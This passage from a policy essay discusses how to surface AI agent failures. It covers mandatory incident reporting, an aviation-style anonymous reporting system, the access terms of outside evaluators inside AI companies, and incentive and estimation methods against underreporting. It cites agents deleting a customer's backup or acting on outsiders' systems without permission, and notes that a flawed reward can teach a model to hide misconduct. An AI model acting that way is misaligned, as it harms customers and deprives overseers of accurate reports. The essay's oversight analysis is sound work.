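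Johnston wants lawmakers to expand the existing laws so that the public learns of the next incident, whichever company it comes from. The difficulty is deciding which incidents companies must report. A law that covered every instance of misalignment would include millions of trivial ones and give companies a reason to stop looking, since they can't report what they haven't found. A duty to report any action an agent takes on an outsider's system without permission would have covered the wiki incident and would be much easier to apply than a test based on catastrophic risk.

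California's law would not cover the deletion of the clinic's backup unless it led to something far worse. If the clinic were in the EU, however, the clinic itself would normally have to notify the data protection authority within 72 hours, because the GDPR treats the accidental loss of patients' records as a data breach.

### Protected reporting, as in aviation

Aviation has dealt for decades with people who are reluctant to report failures. In December 1974, a Trans World Airlines flight crashed into a mountain in Virginia after its crew misunderstood an approach procedure, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mistake. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach other airlines.

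The US set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976 in response to this. Pilots, controllers and others report mistakes and near misses to NASA, which runs the system for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) because pilots were unlikely to confide in the agency that could punish them. NASA removes names and publishes the lessons. If the FAA learns of a violation some other way, it generally waives the penalty for a person who reported it within ten days. The waiver doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents.

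In Kaplow and Shavell's terms, the waiver removes almost all of the penalty for reporting but keeps the penalty for silence. The system has received well over a million reports, which is good evidence that people use such protection but weaker evidence about how many failures still go unreported. NASA itself warns that voluntary reports can't be used to measure how common a problem is.

An AI version could take reports from developers' staff and from business customers, remove identifying details and publish a description of each failure family. Any developer could then build its own practice tasks from the descriptions. No customer's log would have to leave the company, and a small developer could learn from a failure it had never seen. The people writing the descriptions would have to know which details to keep.

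The comparison has limits. A pilot who reports a mistake usually made it, and is often the only one who knows about it. An AI agent's failure is logged whether or not anyone speaks up, and the main danger is that the company won't share the log. Protecting individuals helps staff raise a failure internally or with a regulator, but it doesn't shield the company from bad publicity. Companies might need their own waiver for prompt reports of accidental failures, though lawmakers might reasonably hesitate to grant one to careless firms.

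Existing protections inside companies are narrower. The Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023) now comes with a separate policy on reporting noncompliance and preventing retaliation. But an agent can delete a customer's backup without anyone at Anthropic breaking the scaling policy, so a report of the deletion might not be protected.

### Evaluators inside companies

An evaluator with access to a company's logs doesn't need to wait for the company to disclose a failure, but how much this helps depends on the terms of access. When OpenAI brought in investigators from METR and Redwood Research after the Hugging Face break-in, the company set the scope of the review. Nolan reports that the review covered roughly the week around the breach and that the investigators spent only a few days at OpenAI's offices. It left out a separate compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure that continued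 after that period.

David Krueger, a researcher at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that such groups depend on the goodwill of the companies they investigate and have to consider how much scrutiny they can apply without losing access. He would prefer dozens of investigators with no relationship to the company. This is a real conflict of interest, but the published reviews don't show whether it has changed any findings.

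METR's later work for Anthropic shows how the terms can improve. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that Anthropic could veto their review or redact any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and they did not change their conclusions. But they based the review solely on Anthropic's internal risk report, so they could not have found a failure that the report omitted. They expected different terms for future work after Anthropic's October 2026 announcement, *An update on independent evaluators*. Under the new arrangement, six METR staff have access similar to employees', and Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto what they publish.

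A company can discover failures just by preparing for outside review. Anthropic, for example, found its fourth security incident while preparing transcripts for METR. An evaluator inside the company can also study failures in the company's logs, so it can save its private tests for checking the next model. This exposes users' data to more people, so evaluators should work from rewritten sessions unless they need the originals.

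A company can still withdraw access when an agreement ends. A law requiring access would solve this, as would evaluator funding that didn't depend on the companies' cooperation.

### Separating incident counts from staff rewards

If the disk company pays its safety team a bonus when recorded deletions fall, a team that finds 38 deletions looks worse than one that finds five, even if their agents are equally careless. The team can earn the bonus by training the agents better or by searching less thoroughly for deletions. A flawed reward can similarly teach a model to hide its misconduct. This risk is an inference, because the evidence from the 2026 incidents doesn't show how AI companies pay their safety staff, but the incentive is easy to remove.

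The company could pay for good reporting instead. Kaplow and Shavell note that, in their model, rewarding people for telling the truth could work better than only reducing the penalty, though actual enforcement schemes don't do this. A flat payment for each report would attract trivial and duplicate ones. The company would do better to reward staff for confirmed failures that nobody had recorded, and to judge the model's safety by held-out tests that the team doesn't control.

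Checking whether staff are reporting less requires an estimate of the failures they didn't report. Biologists have a similar problem when they count fish in a lake, and they solve it by comparing two catches. Suppose staff record 30 deletions in a year and customers separately report 12, six of which the staff had already recorded. Staff caught half of the customers' cases. If they also caught half of all the others, then

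total deletions ≈ 30 × 12 / 6 = 60

The estimate is probably too low, because an obvious deletion is more likely to appear on both lists. But a company could use the same method to measure how training on reports affects reporting. It could begin training on the failures reported by half of its product teams, chosen at random, and leave the other half's reports out of training for a year. If the share of customers' cases that staff had already recorded fell from 50% to 35% in the first group and stayed at 50% in the second, the likely cause would be the use of reports for training.
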